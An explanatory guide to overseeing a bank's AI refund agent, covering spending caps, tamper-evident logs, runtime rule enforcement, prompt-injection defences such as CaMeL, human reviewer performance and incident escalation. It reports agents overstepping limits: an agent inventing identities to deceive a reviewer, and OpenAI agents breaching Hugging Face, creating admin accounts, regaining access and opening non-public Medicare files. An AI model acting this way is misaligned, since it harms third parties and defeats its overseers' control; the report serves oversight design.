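Checking each refund separately can miss a harmful total. Hsu and colleagues' catalogue of 55 controls includes caps on value, volume and velocity. For the refund agent, these would limit the amount paid, the number of payments and how quickly they follow one another. The bank can apply each cap to the agent as a whole and to each customer, card and shop. For example, if it allows a customer £300 in automatic refunds over 30 days, a second £200 refund in that period would go to a person.

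Cumulative limits are harder to enforce when many copies of an agent run at once. Suppose £150 of the daily limit remains and two copies each want to pay £100. If both read the remaining amount before either pays, both payments look acceptable, and the bank exceeds its limit by £50. If 200 copies did the same, the excess could be almost £20,000.

*Context Is Not Authority* describes a control system that prevents this by reserving money before each payment. When the agent requests an amount, the system reserves it, confirms the hold and only then gives final authorisation. In the example, the first copy reserves £100, so the second finds only £50 left and has to wait. After the payment, the system compares its figures with what actually happened and updates the agent's remaining authority.

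That comparison matters when a payment system stops responding halfway through a payment. The bank might not know for several minutes whether the £100 was sent. It should keep the money reserved until it finds out, because releasing it sooner could let the agent spend the same £100 of its limit twice.

### Records the agent can't alter

SAFR requires a tamper-evident log that lets software add entries but not change them. It also calls for a record independent of anyone with a stake in how the events are later described. Neither the refund agent nor the staff who run it should therefore be able to edit the log.

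A common way to make tampering evident is to include in each log entry a hash of the previous entry. If somebody alters Monday's record of a £40 refund, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The bank can also send the latest hash to its auditors every day, so nobody can rewrite the whole log unnoticed.

A secure log can still be incomplete. Each night, the bank could compare the refunds in the log with those in its payment system. If the log contains 50,000 approved refunds and the payment system contains 50,003, the bank paid three refunds without a recorded check. It should find out how that happened, even if all three customers were owed the money.

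*Faramesh* (2026) presents a design for a similar control system that stores enough information to repeat each decision later. The same action, rules and state should produce the same result. This helps investigators tell whether a wrong refund passed because the bank's rules were too loose or because the software misapplied them.

### When the check itself fails

The checking software will sometimes break down, and the bank has to decide beforehand what happens to actions while it is down. *Faramesh* denies them, which engineers call *failing closed*. At an average of about 35 requests a minute, a ten-minute breakdown would delay around 350 refunds. Letting refunds through unchecked would avoid this short wait, but a fault that paid ten unwarranted refunds a second could cost £240,000 in those ten minutes.

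The bank can choose a different response for each kind of action. The *Fail-closed behavior guide*, documentation from a small open-source project, describes a gateway that won't start if it can't read its rules, because none of its decisions would be trustworthy. It also blocks any action that no rule covers. If the log can't be written to, the gateway blocks actions that are risky or change data but still allows low-risk reads. The bank might be stricter about reading customers' data, since it could later need to establish whose records the agent had opened.

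Refusing some actions is more dangerous than allowing them without a check. An agent that blocks stolen cards should probably be able to continue when the check breaks down, because wrongly blocking a card is an inconvenience, while failing to block a stolen one lets a thief keep spending. Hsu and colleagues class blocking a card as partially reversible and moving funds as irreversible. The bank could let the agent block cards without a check, review those blocks afterwards, and hold back any movement of funds.

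### Published tests of rule enforcement

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing and enforcing rules for agents. Each rule names a triggering event, conditions to test and a response, such as blocking the action or asking the user. In tests, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code and all hazardous actions by agents that control simulated robots. Self-driving vehicles followed every traffic law in the tests. Checking the rules added only milliseconds.

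The results were weaker when a language model wrote the rules. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, now an old model, identified 87% of the risky code and 71% of the hazards in the robot tests. This suggests that people should review and test rules drafted by a language model before a bank deploys them.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that protects agents from hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. One language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads the outside material but can't use tools. Other software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules before making it. Text in an email can therefore supply a date or an amount, but it can't add a new step to the program.

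The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL's security guarantees in place, compared with 84% without CaMeL. With CaMeL, it also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes an agent slower and more expensive to run. The guarantees cover only the hidden instructions CaMeL was designed for, and they hold only if the user is honest. They could help protect the refund agent from instructions hidden in a shop's payment description, but not from a customer who lies about a parcel.

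With CaMeL, the agent completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than without it. If the refund agent's completions fell by the same share, staff would have to handle about 4,200 more requests a day, which would take 140 hours at two minutes each. The actual figure could be very different, because refunds are much more uniform than the tasks in AgentDojo. Both teams tested their own systems on simulations or benchmarks, so neither result shows how many wrong refunds a bank would prevent.

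Delay is unlikely to be a problem for refunds, because no customer would notice a check that took a fifth of a second. Wrongly refused refunds could be much more expensive. Suppose the rules stop 45 of the agent's 50 daily errors but also block 0.5% of correct refunds. The bank saves £1,800 a day but wrongly refuses about 250 customers, whose complaints cost £6,250 at £25 each. To break even on ordinary errors, the bank could wrongly refuse at most 72 customers a day, or about 0.14% of those with valid claims.

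A check with a net cost of £4,450 a day might still be worthwhile if it prevented rare but very large losses. A fault paying ten unwarranted refunds a second would lose £360,000 in 15 minutes, as much as the check costs in 81 days. But an hourly cap would prevent much of that loss for less money. It would be better to refer doubtful refunds to a person and automatically refuse only clear violations.

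### Wrong actions that break no rule

Many of the refund agent's errors would satisfy every rule in the bank's software. If the agent accepts a false claim that a coat arrived damaged, the refund may still be below £200, no larger than the original payment and sent to the right card. *Faramesh* acknowledges that its framework doesn't address whether an agent's intent is correct. PYMNTS similarly argues that the biggest risk with finance agents comes from an agent that does exactly what it has permission to do.

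The bank can reduce this problem by turning more of its policy into conditions that software can test. For a double charge, it could require a record of two payments of the same amount to the same shop within 24 hours. For a returned item, it could require a delivery company's record of the return. Each new condition also blocks some honest customers, such as those who returned the coat to a shop, so the bank has to send them to a person or accept weaker evidence.

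A second AI model could judge claims that rules can't settle, which is the purpose of SAFR's probabilistic controls. But it might accept the same plausible stories as the first model. Rules can prevent certain payments, but most refund decisions require some judgement, and for those the bank still depends on validation before launch and random checks afterwards.

### Harm spread over many permitted actions

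Cumulative limits catch some harm that builds up over many small payments, but only if the bank counts the right thing. If an update makes the agent stop deducting a £5 return charge from half of its refunds, the bank loses £125,000 a day. Every refund is still below the cap and no larger than the original purchase, no customer receives much extra, and the daily total rises only from £2 million to £2.125 million.

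A random sample would reveal this fault at once, since about 250 of the 500 refunds that staff check each day would be wrong. Sampling can therefore reveal common, minor errors that no rule covers, but it would probably miss rare, severe ones, which rules can stop.

Several agents can also cause harm together while each stays within its own permissions. Hsu and colleagues point out that agents working together can gain capabilities that no single agent has. For example, if one agent may read customers' medical complaints and another may write to shops, together they can disclose a customer's illness, which neither could do alone. The bank has to test such combinations as a system and limit which information agents may pass on, though a combination that nobody thought to test could still cause harm.

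### When the agent describes its action wrongly

SAFR relies partly on the agent's own account of what it did. An agent can misread a transaction and declare a double charge that never happened. According to the white paper, an agent's declared trace could also be false but internally consistent under a sophisticated attack.

Agents also sometimes mislead people without an outside attack. SC Media reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 formal safety tests of agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. The tests caught these actions before they did any real harm.

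The bank should therefore verify the facts behind a request without relying on the agent's description. If the envelope mentions two £40 payments, the bank can look them up in the card records. Boksic proposes comparing the agent's declared trace with a separate record of the requests it sent. Treblle, which published the proposal on its site, sells software that makes such records, but the argument is sound whichever product a bank uses.

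*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft for an internet standard, proposes that an agent sign a declaration at every step, stating what it believes it is doing, on what basis and with how much confidence. This could make agents' mistakes easier to investigate, because an auditor could compare the agent's stated belief with the facts at that moment. A signature shows who made a declaration and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the declaration is true.

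The bank can check an agent's claims about the bank's own records much more easily than claims about the outside world. If a customer says a parcel never arrived and the delivery company's records wrongly show the same, the bank will pay a refund it doesn't owe, because the agent's declaration, the separate record of its requests and the runtime check will all be consistent.

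## When should a person decide, and how well do people do it?

Fixed rules can't settle some claims, such as a claim that a coat arrived damaged, so the bank may want a person to judge them. A *referral* sends one proposed action to a person, who decides on it before it takes effect. Referrals help only if the bank refers the right cases and the reviewers notice what is wrong with them.

### Which refunds should go to a person

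IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones and unusual behaviour. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company MongoDB, suggests looking at customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. SAFR's factors are much the same. For the refund agent, they might lead to these rules:

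| Factor | Refer the case if |
|---|---|
| Value | The refund is above £150 |
| Reversibility | The customer is closing the account, so the bank may not be able to recover a mistaken refund |
| Novelty | The claim is unlike any in the validation tests |
| Uncertainty | The shop's records contradict the customer's account |
| Effect on the customer | The agent wants to refuse a customer who is in financial difficulty |

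The last rule covers a refusal because a bank that referred only payments would never review the customers its agent wrongly turned away.

Applying each rule separately can waste reviewers' time. A £160 refund with perfect records would go to a person, while a fairly doubtful £60 one might not. A better rule combines the factors and refers a refund when

*p* × *L* × *q* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the refund is wrong, *L* is what the bank would lose, *q* is the chance that a reviewer would stop it, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose a five-minute review costs £2 and reviewers stop 70% of the wrong refunds they see. A £40 refund is then worth referring if the chance that it is wrong is above about 7%, and a £200 refund if the chance is above about 1.4%. The bank should estimate *p* from past cases, since the agent's confidence may be badly calibrated.

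Some actions shouldn't be referred to a human reviewer because the reviewer couldn't judge them. In an example from IMDA, the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent isn't used for the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

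### How many reviews can the bank handle?

IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May. The number of decisions and the number of staff both depend on which of the framework's four levels of human involvement the bank chooses.

| IMDA's level | What it means for the refund agent | Decisions a day before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | A person approves every look-up and every payment | More than 50,000 |
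| Agent and human collaborate | A person approves every payment and can take over a case | 50,000 |
| Agent operates, human approves | A person approves only the refunds that the rules refer | 1,000, if the rules refer 2% |
| Agent operates, human observes | Staff check some refunds afterwards | None |

At five minutes each, approving all 50,000 payments would take almost 700 reviewers working six hours a day. Reviewing only 2% of them would take 83 hours, or about 14 reviewers. If the bank pays refunds seven days a week and each reviewer works five, it needs about 20 reviewers to have 14 at work each day, before allowing for holidays and illness.

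Suppose the referral rules send reviewers 40 of the day's 50 wrong refunds, and the reviewers stop 70% of those. They stop 28 and approve 12. The other 10 never reach a reviewer, so 22 wrong refunds go through.

At £2 a review, the bank spends £2,000 a day to stop 28 refunds, which would have cost only £1,120 at the average refund size. The reviews pay for themselves only if the refunds they stop average more than about £71, so there is good reason to refer mainly large ones. High review costs aren't unusual. According to The Business Times, the consultancy McKinsey found that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

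The bank could try to catch more errors by referring more refunds to the same 14 people, but this could make things worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of cases reviewed so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each case until reliability reaches 20%. In a set of 125 actions by coding agents, referring 64% of them let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while referring all of them let 57% through.

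The table applies the same formula to the bank's 14 reviewers. The numbers of wrong refunds referred are invented and based on the assumption that the most suspicious cases are the easiest to find.

| Referrals a day | Wrong refunds among them | Cases per reviewer | Share stopped | Wrong refunds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 36 | 96% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 71 | 70% | 28 |
| 2,000 | 45 | 143 | 45% | 20 |

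Under these assumptions, the bank would stop slightly more wrong refunds if it halved the number of referrals, and far fewer if it doubled them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and didn't fit the formula to real people. But a bank can usually find out later whether it owed a refund, so it can measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes over a shift and set the number of referrals accordingly.

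### How often reviewers miss serious errors

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to disagree about how to do the work.

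Anthropic then ran a more direct test, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse, although these testers did much worse from the start than his formula assumes.

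An automatic check, in which a language model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been independent of the model's.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. An earlier version of the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

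People do better when they have time to examine the work, but they still leave many defects unfixed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with basic or better Python skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied automatic tests but had a hidden defect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

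Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. Skill seemed to help too. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

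### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The size of the effect may not carry over to practice, because users might quickly lose trust in a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

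Other experiments found much less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% among pathologists, who were often reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

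The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found similar reluctance among professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. Its researchers first had 528 people do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, showed each of them 12 pairs of applicants drawn from the first group, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third of the professionals chose without advice. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest saw those of a "fair" system that didn't. The researchers told participants which system they had.

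Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the professionals followed both systems about equally, and neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system.

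The biased recommendations still affected their choices. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This bias disappeared when they used the fair system, and became a bias against women when they used the generic system, which strongly favoured men. Reviewers can therefore reject a lot of good advice without filtering out the bad. The experiment involved small sums and a choice between two people, so its percentages don't apply directly to refunds. But it shows that a bank can't take frequent disagreement with an agent as proof of good oversight.

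Wrong refusals can also cost more than reviewers save. If the refund reviewers refused 5% of the 960 valid refunds referred to them, they would turn away 48 customers a day. At £25 a complaint, those refusals would cost £1,200, more than the £1,120 the reviewers saved by stopping 28 average-sized wrong refunds.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough information to disagree with the agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that this information may lie outside the action being reviewed. A £40 refund for a missing parcel looks reasonable until the reviewer sees that it is the customer's fifth missing parcel this year. Approval requests can also omit what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the request showed users a command but not its effect on their files.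 In another 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests.

Clearer screens won't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A bank should therefore judge a new screen by how many errors reviewers catch with it rather than by how confident they feel.

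Reviewers should work out the right amount before they see the agent's, as in the checks of completed refunds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring.

Reviewers also need time to use that information. The bank shouldn't pay them per case, because the five-minute review will soon shrink to one minute. They also need to know the subject. For refunds, knowing the refund policy and the usual frauds matters more than knowing how language models work.

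Finally, reviewers need the power to refuse, and it must be convenient to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when corrections took extra effort. If a refusal requires a written reason and an approval takes one click, the bank is encouraging approvals. But reasons help show why reviewers disagree with the agent, and *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends letting reviewers justify their overrides. A fair compromise is to require a short reason for either decision, at least for large refunds.

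In follow-up interviews, the professionals in that experiment saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI. The bank should put in writing that reviewers may refuse any refund they can't verify, and their manager shouldn't have a target for how quickly customers get their money.

A refusal must also stop the agent from trying the same thing another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users choose between denying a single action and ruling out an entire approach. Otherwise, the refund agent might respond to a refused £190 payment by proposing two of £95. Sometimes it is best to change a proposed action instead of approving or refusing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon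 service that lets a person edit the details of an action or add information before it goes ahead. A refund reviewer could use this to correct £190 to £19.

### If nobody answers

IMDA recommends denying an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. Claude Code follows a similar rule. If its automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person. If it is running without a person to ask, the process ends.

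Denying a refund payment should mean holding it, because the customer may well be owed the money. The bank could tell the customer that a person is reviewing the claim, and pass the claim to a second reviewer after four hours and to a manager after a day. It should never pay automatically when the time runs out, because a fraudster could then get paid by sending claims when reviewers are busiest.

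Small staff shortages can cause long delays. Each reviewer can handle 72 cases in six hours, so if two of the 14 are ill, the other 12 get through 864 of the day's 1,000 referrals. The backlog grows by 136 a day and reaches 952 after a week, by which time a new case waits more than a day. The bank should have extra reviewers on call or narrow its referral rules in advance, for example by temporarily paying doubtful refunds below £20 and checking them later.

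An attacker could also overload the reviewers. Turan simulated an agent that hides one malicious action among harmless ones. Under a policy that referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack had a 40% chance of success with 50 harmless actions. Under a policy that referred only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. The bank can protect its reviewers by grouping claims from the same customer or shop into one case and putting large refunds first in the queue.

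### Does human approval give false assurance?

One argument for human approval is accountability, since a customer or auditor can ask a named person why the bank made a payment. The Business Times article suggests that this may justify a checkpoint even if reviewers rarely intervene. But the bank answers for its agent whether or not an employee approved the payment. An employee who has a minute per case and sees only the agent's summary can be blamed for a mistake they had no realistic chance of preventing. If a checkpoint exists mainly to create a record, the bank shouldn't also count it as protection against errors.

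Another argument for keeping people involved is contestability, which means that a customer can challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. This is a strong argument, but it requires review after the decision, not approval of every decision beforehand. Appeals suit human reviewers well because there are fewer appeals than decisions, and the customer has a strong incentive to supply evidence that the agent missed. Appeals can't replace checks before payment, though, because overpaid customers rarely complain.

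People can also handle cases that the policy's writers did not foresee. After a flood closes a town's post office, a reviewer might realise that the usual deadline for returns makes no sense there. However, the reviewer can help only if the case reaches them, and an unforeseen case may not match any referral rule. The bank could therefore also refer a few refunds at random and let customers ask for a person.

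The main argument against human approval is that it can make managers feel safe enough to remove other protections. Suppose the bank raises the £200 cap to £2,000 because a person will approve every refund above £200. If ten wrong refunds a day fall in that range, averaging £1,000, and reviewers miss 30% of them, the bank loses £3,000 a day, more than all 50 wrong refunds cost before. Citigroup also had a person at the last step, who dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click.

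People missed planted errors so often in these experiments that a bank shouldn't relax a limit because of human approval until it has measured how well its reviewers perform. Human approval is easiest to justify for a few large or unusual cases, with the fixed limits still in place.

### Measuring a checkpoint

IMDA's May revision added advice to track how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean reviewers approve everything without looking, and very short response times may mean they are tired or too trusting. IMDA also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

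Override rates are hard to interpret alone. With 40 wrong refunds among 1,000 referrals, even a perfect team would approve 96% of them.

| Reviewers | Share approved | Wrong refunds stopped, out of 40 | Valid refunds refused, out of 960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 96% | 40 | 0 |
| Stop 70% of wrong refunds | 97.2% | 28 | 0 |
| Refuse 4% at random | 96% | About 2 | About 38 |
| Approve everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |

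A team that refused refunds at random could have the same override rate as a perfect one. The bank therefore has to find out what reviewers miss and whether their refusals are right.

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how often reviewers miss them. Validators could add 20 invented wrong refunds to the queue each day, with software that cancels the payment if a reviewer approves one. After 20 days they would have 400 results. If reviewers stopped 280, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, give or take 4.5 percentage points. Each of the 14 reviewers would have seen only about 29, so the margin for an individual would be about 17 points, which is too wide to judge anyone's performance after a month.

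The planted cases should resemble errors the agent has made, including some that took a long time to discover. If they are too obvious, the reviewers will look better than they are. Re-checking real approvals avoids this problem but finds fewer misses. If reviewers approve 12 wrong refunds among roughly 970 approvals, a second team that re-checks 100 approvals a day will find about one.

The second team should also look at the refunds that reviewers refused, without knowing who was right. If reviewers refused 76 in a day and the bank owed 48 of those customers their money, most of the overrides were wrong. The team can then look for a common cause, such as a confusing sentence in the policy. A checkpoint that mostly overturns good decisions is worse than no checkpoint, so the team should check whether the agent would have made the same mistake without the reviewer.

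The bank should tell reviewers how they did. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the gain. The benefit of a single warning may be brief. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the bank should spread planted errors throughout the day and tell reviewers immediately when they miss one.

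## What should happen once an agent has overstepped?

Some wrong payments will get past the tests, the runtime checks and the reviewers. Staff then need an *escalation procedure*, a written rule on whom to tell about a problem, how soon to tell them, and what they may order.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. a provider's update makes one in ten of the refund agent's payments wrong. The agent handles about 2,080 requests an hour, so by the time an employee notices at 3 p.m., it has paid roughly 12,500 refunds. About 1,250 of them, worth £50,000, were wrong. The bank might divide the work that follows like this:

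| Step | Who decides | What the agent's owner may do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Anyone can raise the alarm, which goes to the payments duty manager and the risk team | Receive the alarm, but not close it |
| Stop | The duty manager, the owner or the deputy, each acting alone | Stop the agent |
| Withdrawal of access | The security team | List what the agent uses |
| Unfinished payments | The payments team | Explain individual cases |
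| Reversal | The head of complaints, on the payments team's advice | Suggest cases |
| Preservation of records | The security team makes a copy and internal audit keeps it | Read the copy |
| Notice to those affected | The compliance officer | Correct errors, but not delay it |
| Investigation | The validators, or an outsider if the validation was at fault | Give evidence |
| Restart | The chief risk officer, on the validators' advice | Apply for it |

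The head of card refunds, who owns the agent, may be the first to notice a fault, so the owner should be able to stop the agent. But the owner wants refunds to go out quickly and probably asked for the agent. An owner with every power in the table could call the fault minor, restart the agent the same evening and decide not to tell customers. Nobody else in the bank would have the records needed to challenge those decisions. A small firm could combine several of these jobs, as long as the owner can't decide alone whether to notify customers or restart the agent.

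### Stopping before anyone knows the cause

OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop its agents two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to a test of the agents' hacking skills. The agents were using a shared software store to exchange messages and reach other systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

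The responders had found the activity and linked it to the right test, but they probably had no clear rule on what required a stop. A business owner protecting a product doesn't seem to have been the problem. OpenAI has since said it is writing rules on what requires a stop and clarifying who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart. On-call staff must now respond to the most severe alarms at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alarm is false.

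Whether to stop the refund agent by default depends on what a needless stop would cost. Stopping the agent for half an hour delays about 1,040 refunds. If one customer in 100 complains, at £25 a complaint, the stop costs the bank £260. Letting the faulty update run for another half-hour costs about £4,200, so the duty manager should stop the agent if the chance of a real fault is above about 6%. If a fault made the agent pay ten unwarranted refunds a second, half an hour would cost £720,000, and even a 0.04% chance of that fault would justify a stop. In that case, software should stop the agent without waiting for a person to decide.

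A delay in stopping an agent also gives it more time to do damage. On 19 July OpenAI received another alarm at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials, in OpenAI's own systems.

### Removing what the agent leaves behind

Halting an agent doesn't remove the accounts it has opened or the agents it has started. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and shut down six programs the models had started. The day before, agents running on a different model had found keys and code left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access.

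The bank's security team should therefore withdraw the credentials of the refund agent and every helper it created, and replace any key the agent could have copied. Withdrawing the credentials is much easier if the platform ties the helpers' credentials to the agent's, so that cancelling the agent's also cancels theirs. The team also has to look for scheduled tasks and for requests the agent has already passed to other agents. The owner of the fraud-flagging agent needs to be warned that six hours of refund records may be wrong.

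OpenAI's shutdown took more than a week. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work on the family of models involved. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model. Four days later, staff found and shut down another version from the same family. A complete register would have made that version easier to find.

### Unfinished payments and reversals

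If each refund takes three minutes, the agent will be partway through about 100 when the duty manager stops it. The payments team can cancel any refunds the agent hasn't sent, but should leave completed ones until somebody has checked them. Refunds are harder to deal with if the agent sent an instruction but received no confirmation, because sending the payment again could pay the customer twice. If every refund has a unique reference number, the payment system can refuse a second payment with the same number.

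Reversing payments too quickly can harm customers who did nothing wrong. Suppose a search of the day's 12,500 refunds flags 1,400 as suspicious, of which 1,150 are wrong. If the bank reversed all 1,400, it would take £10,000 from 250 customers who were owed the money. Checking all 1,400 first would take about 47 hours at two minutes each, which several employees could finish in a day or two. The search would still miss 100 wrong refunds worth £4,000.

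The bank should start with customers whom the agent wrongly refused, since they are still waiting for money. It should warn overpaid customers before charging their cards again, because an unexpected charge could leave someone without enough money for rent. Letting customers keep very small overpayments may be cheaper than recovering them. The refund agent shouldn't carry out the reversals, since it may judge these payments no better the second time.

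### Copying the records first

The security team should copy the records as soon as the agent stops, before anyone repairs or deletes anything. When OpenAI took its compromised software store offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage. It collected the agents' later messages on 20 July, after agents had gained control of parts of the system that held those messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) considered it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

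A log that the agents couldn't alter would have settled the question. The security team's copy should also include the refund agent's instructions, memory and model version, so that investigators can reproduce the conditions in which it acted.

### From event to detection to notice

Two OpenAI incidents show where time was lost. One, the attack on Hugging Face, ran from 11 to 13 July. In the other, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The Medicare dates below are in Australian time (the breach took place on 18 June, California time).

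| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gained access | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI detected the problem | Alarm on 19 July, link found on 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| From event to detection | 8 to 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| From detection to notice | About a day | At least 29 days |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The companies connected the breach to OpenAI's agents only after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

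The eight days also make OpenAI's detection look better than it was, because staff had seen warning signs before the attack began. In late May, a month before the June alarm, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it makes that claim with hindsight, and an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

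In the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow to detect and report the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, citing documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it called billions of agent runs, and that its security team had documented it by 12 August. The team could have sent a short warning before the review was finished, though a review that large may have turned up many cases to sort through. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records.

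OpenAI emailed the notice to an address that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They took the portal offline on 15 September, more than five days after the email arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September. Information Age reports that officials had rated the incident's impact as low. That rating was reasonable given the data lost, but it didn't reflect how unusual the incident was, since this may have been the first time an AI agent had hacked a government website.

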